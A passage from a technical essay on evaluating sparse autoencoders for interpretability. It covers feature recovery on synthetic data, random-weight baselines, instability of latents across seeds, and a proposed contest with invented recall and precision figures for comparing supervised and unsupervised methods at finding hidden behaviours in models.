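Artificial data with known features can test whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has also found the features behind them. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the top-k SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the task wasn't impossible. An SAE that reconstructs activations well could therefore miss a behaviour that the model rarely shows.

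Another baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge which tokens had activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger Pythia models, its judgements were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models.

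The descriptions could still be correct, because a random network gives each word a consistent activation and an SAE can find a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. A good description shows that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but the model may never have learned that pattern or used it to produce a behaviour. The random model is a suitable baseline for claims about what a model learned, but it matters less to someone who only wants a detector.

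### Report what happens with another seed

The latents that an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed, so a comparison should cover several seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. To compare two SAEs, they paired the latents one to one to maximise total similarity, once by reading direction and once by writing direction. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

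Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Many of these latents had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

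A search that finds a behaviour using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with one random seed might miss it with another. Researchers who use public SAEs may not notice this problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in GemmaScope started from the same seed. Stability also depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs with the original sparsity penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap between seeds.

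Similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of one design on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but shared only 2% of its latents with the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Scores on RAVEL and several other tests didn't rise consistently with more data, so a researcher couldn't have used them to tell whether the latents had stopped changing.

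Instability might matter less than one would expect from these numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, and most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Together, the unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in every run. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to have divided this subspace into different directions, like two sets of axes in the same plane.

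For a hidden behaviour, this is only partly reassuring. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A rare behaviour may well depend on rare latents, and removing the behaviour would hardly change an average over ordinary text. More runs may not help much either. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if at most 5% of other runs contain a match, so the chance that ten further runs include at least one match is at most $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

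A search can be reliable even if the latents differ between seeds, because two SAEs could lead an auditor to the same behaviour through different latents. It would therefore be more useful to report how many behaviours each seed finds and how many turn up with every seed, along with the overlap between latents. Supervised methods often start from random weights too, and should meet the same requirement.

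### Two separate contests

A comparison could meet all these conditions and still miss the main reason for using unsupervised methods, which is to find behaviours that nobody has named. A supervised method has to be told which behaviour to look for, which gives it an advantage on named behaviours and rules it out for unnamed ones. A fair comparison should therefore test accuracy on named behaviours separately from the discovery of unnamed ones.

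| | Accuracy | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What the contestants receive | A list of named behaviours | A model with behaviours that only the organisers know |
| What is equal for all | Cost of training and selection labels | Cost of inspection |
| Main score | Effect and isolation | Share of the hidden behaviours found |
| Important rivals | DAS, probes, prompting, a random dictionary with labelled selection | Reading the model's outputs, testing a list of guesses, inspecting random candidates |

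Inspection time in the discovery contest is all the time that people or language models spend reading candidates, trying prompts and checking suspicions. Supervised methods can take part if someone supplies guesses, but the time spent producing and testing those guesses also counts. AuditBench was already close to such a contest.

The discovery contest relies on planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to find. In an ordinary model, we can only estimate the total number of behaviours, for instance by comparing two separate searches, as ecologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one search finds four behaviours, another finds six, and two are the same, the estimate is $4 \times 6 / 2 = 12$. This assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the most prominent behaviours, they will overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate will be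 too low.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model has ten hidden behaviours, and an unsupervised method produces 1,000 candidate features. An auditor has time to inspect 50 of them and finds four behaviours through four distinct features. All the numbers in this example are invented. Recall is the share of hidden behaviours found, and precision is the share of inspected candidates that led to one:

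$$\text{recall} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{50} = 8\%.$$

The low precision may be acceptable, because the auditor has already done the 46 useless inspections. Recall has to count distinct behaviours. If 20 of the 50 features had matched the same behaviour, precision would have been 40% but recall only 10%.

Now give a supervised method six correct guesses in advance. If it finds a working feature for each, it covers six of the ten behaviours with six features:

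$$\text{recall} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{6}{6} = 100\%.$$

This apparently easy win is unfair because whoever made the guesses had discovered the behaviours before the method ran. In a fairer comparison, researchers would spend the same inspection time writing and testing 50 guesses.

| Approach | Behaviours found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised search, 50 candidates inspected | 4 | 40% | 8% |
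| Supervised method, six correct guesses supplied | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| Supervised method, no guesses | 0 | 0% | – |
| Supervised method, 50 guesses tested, six correct | 6 | 60% | 12% |
| 50 of the 1,000 candidates inspected at random | 0.5 on average | 5% | 1% |

The last row assumes that each behaviour has exactly one useful feature among the 1,000. The search did eight times better than that, so the method for choosing which candidates to inspect clearly helped. But someone who got six hits from 50 guesses would still have beaten the search.

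It also matters which behaviours the search found. If all four were among the six correct guesses, the search added nothing. But if two were new, the search and the guesses together found eight, and an auditor would have good reason to run the search despite its lower recall, because the guesses alone would have missed those two.

An auditor can also find a behaviour without finding a disentangled feature for it. Once the auditor has named the four behaviours, the organisers can test the corresponding features for effect and isolation. If only one feature passes both tests, the auditor has discovered 40% of the behaviours but disentangled only 10%.

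Ten behaviours are also too few for a firm conclusion. If they are a random sample of the behaviours the auditor cares about, a recall of 40% has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%, so the difference between finding four and finding six could easily be due to chance. A fair comparison would need many more behaviours, probably spread over many models.

### What would count as success or failure

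In the accuracy comparison, an unsupervised method would succeed if its features matched the best supervised ones on both effect and isolation, using the same number of labels and covering the whole list of behaviours. It would also have to beat, across several seeds, a random dictionary whose features were selected with the same labels. A tie at ten labels per behaviour would be much more useful than a tie at 7,000, because few behaviours have thousands of labels. The method would fail if supervised methods did better at every number of labels, or if the random dictionary did just as well as the method.

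To succeed at discovery, the method would have to reveal behaviours that competing methods missed given the same amount of inspection. The auditor would then confirm each behaviour in the unmodified model, with an ordinary prompt and no steering. A single confirmed behaviour could justify the effort if it were dangerous, but showing that the method works in general would require a repeatable advantage over reading outputs and testing guesses. The method's own features would also have to pass the tests for effect and isolation before they could be called disentangled.

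An unsupervised method would fail at discovery if people could find everything it found by reading the model's outputs with no more effort, or if auditors recognised the relevant features only after learning the answers. Being less accurate than a supervised method would not count as a failure at discovery.
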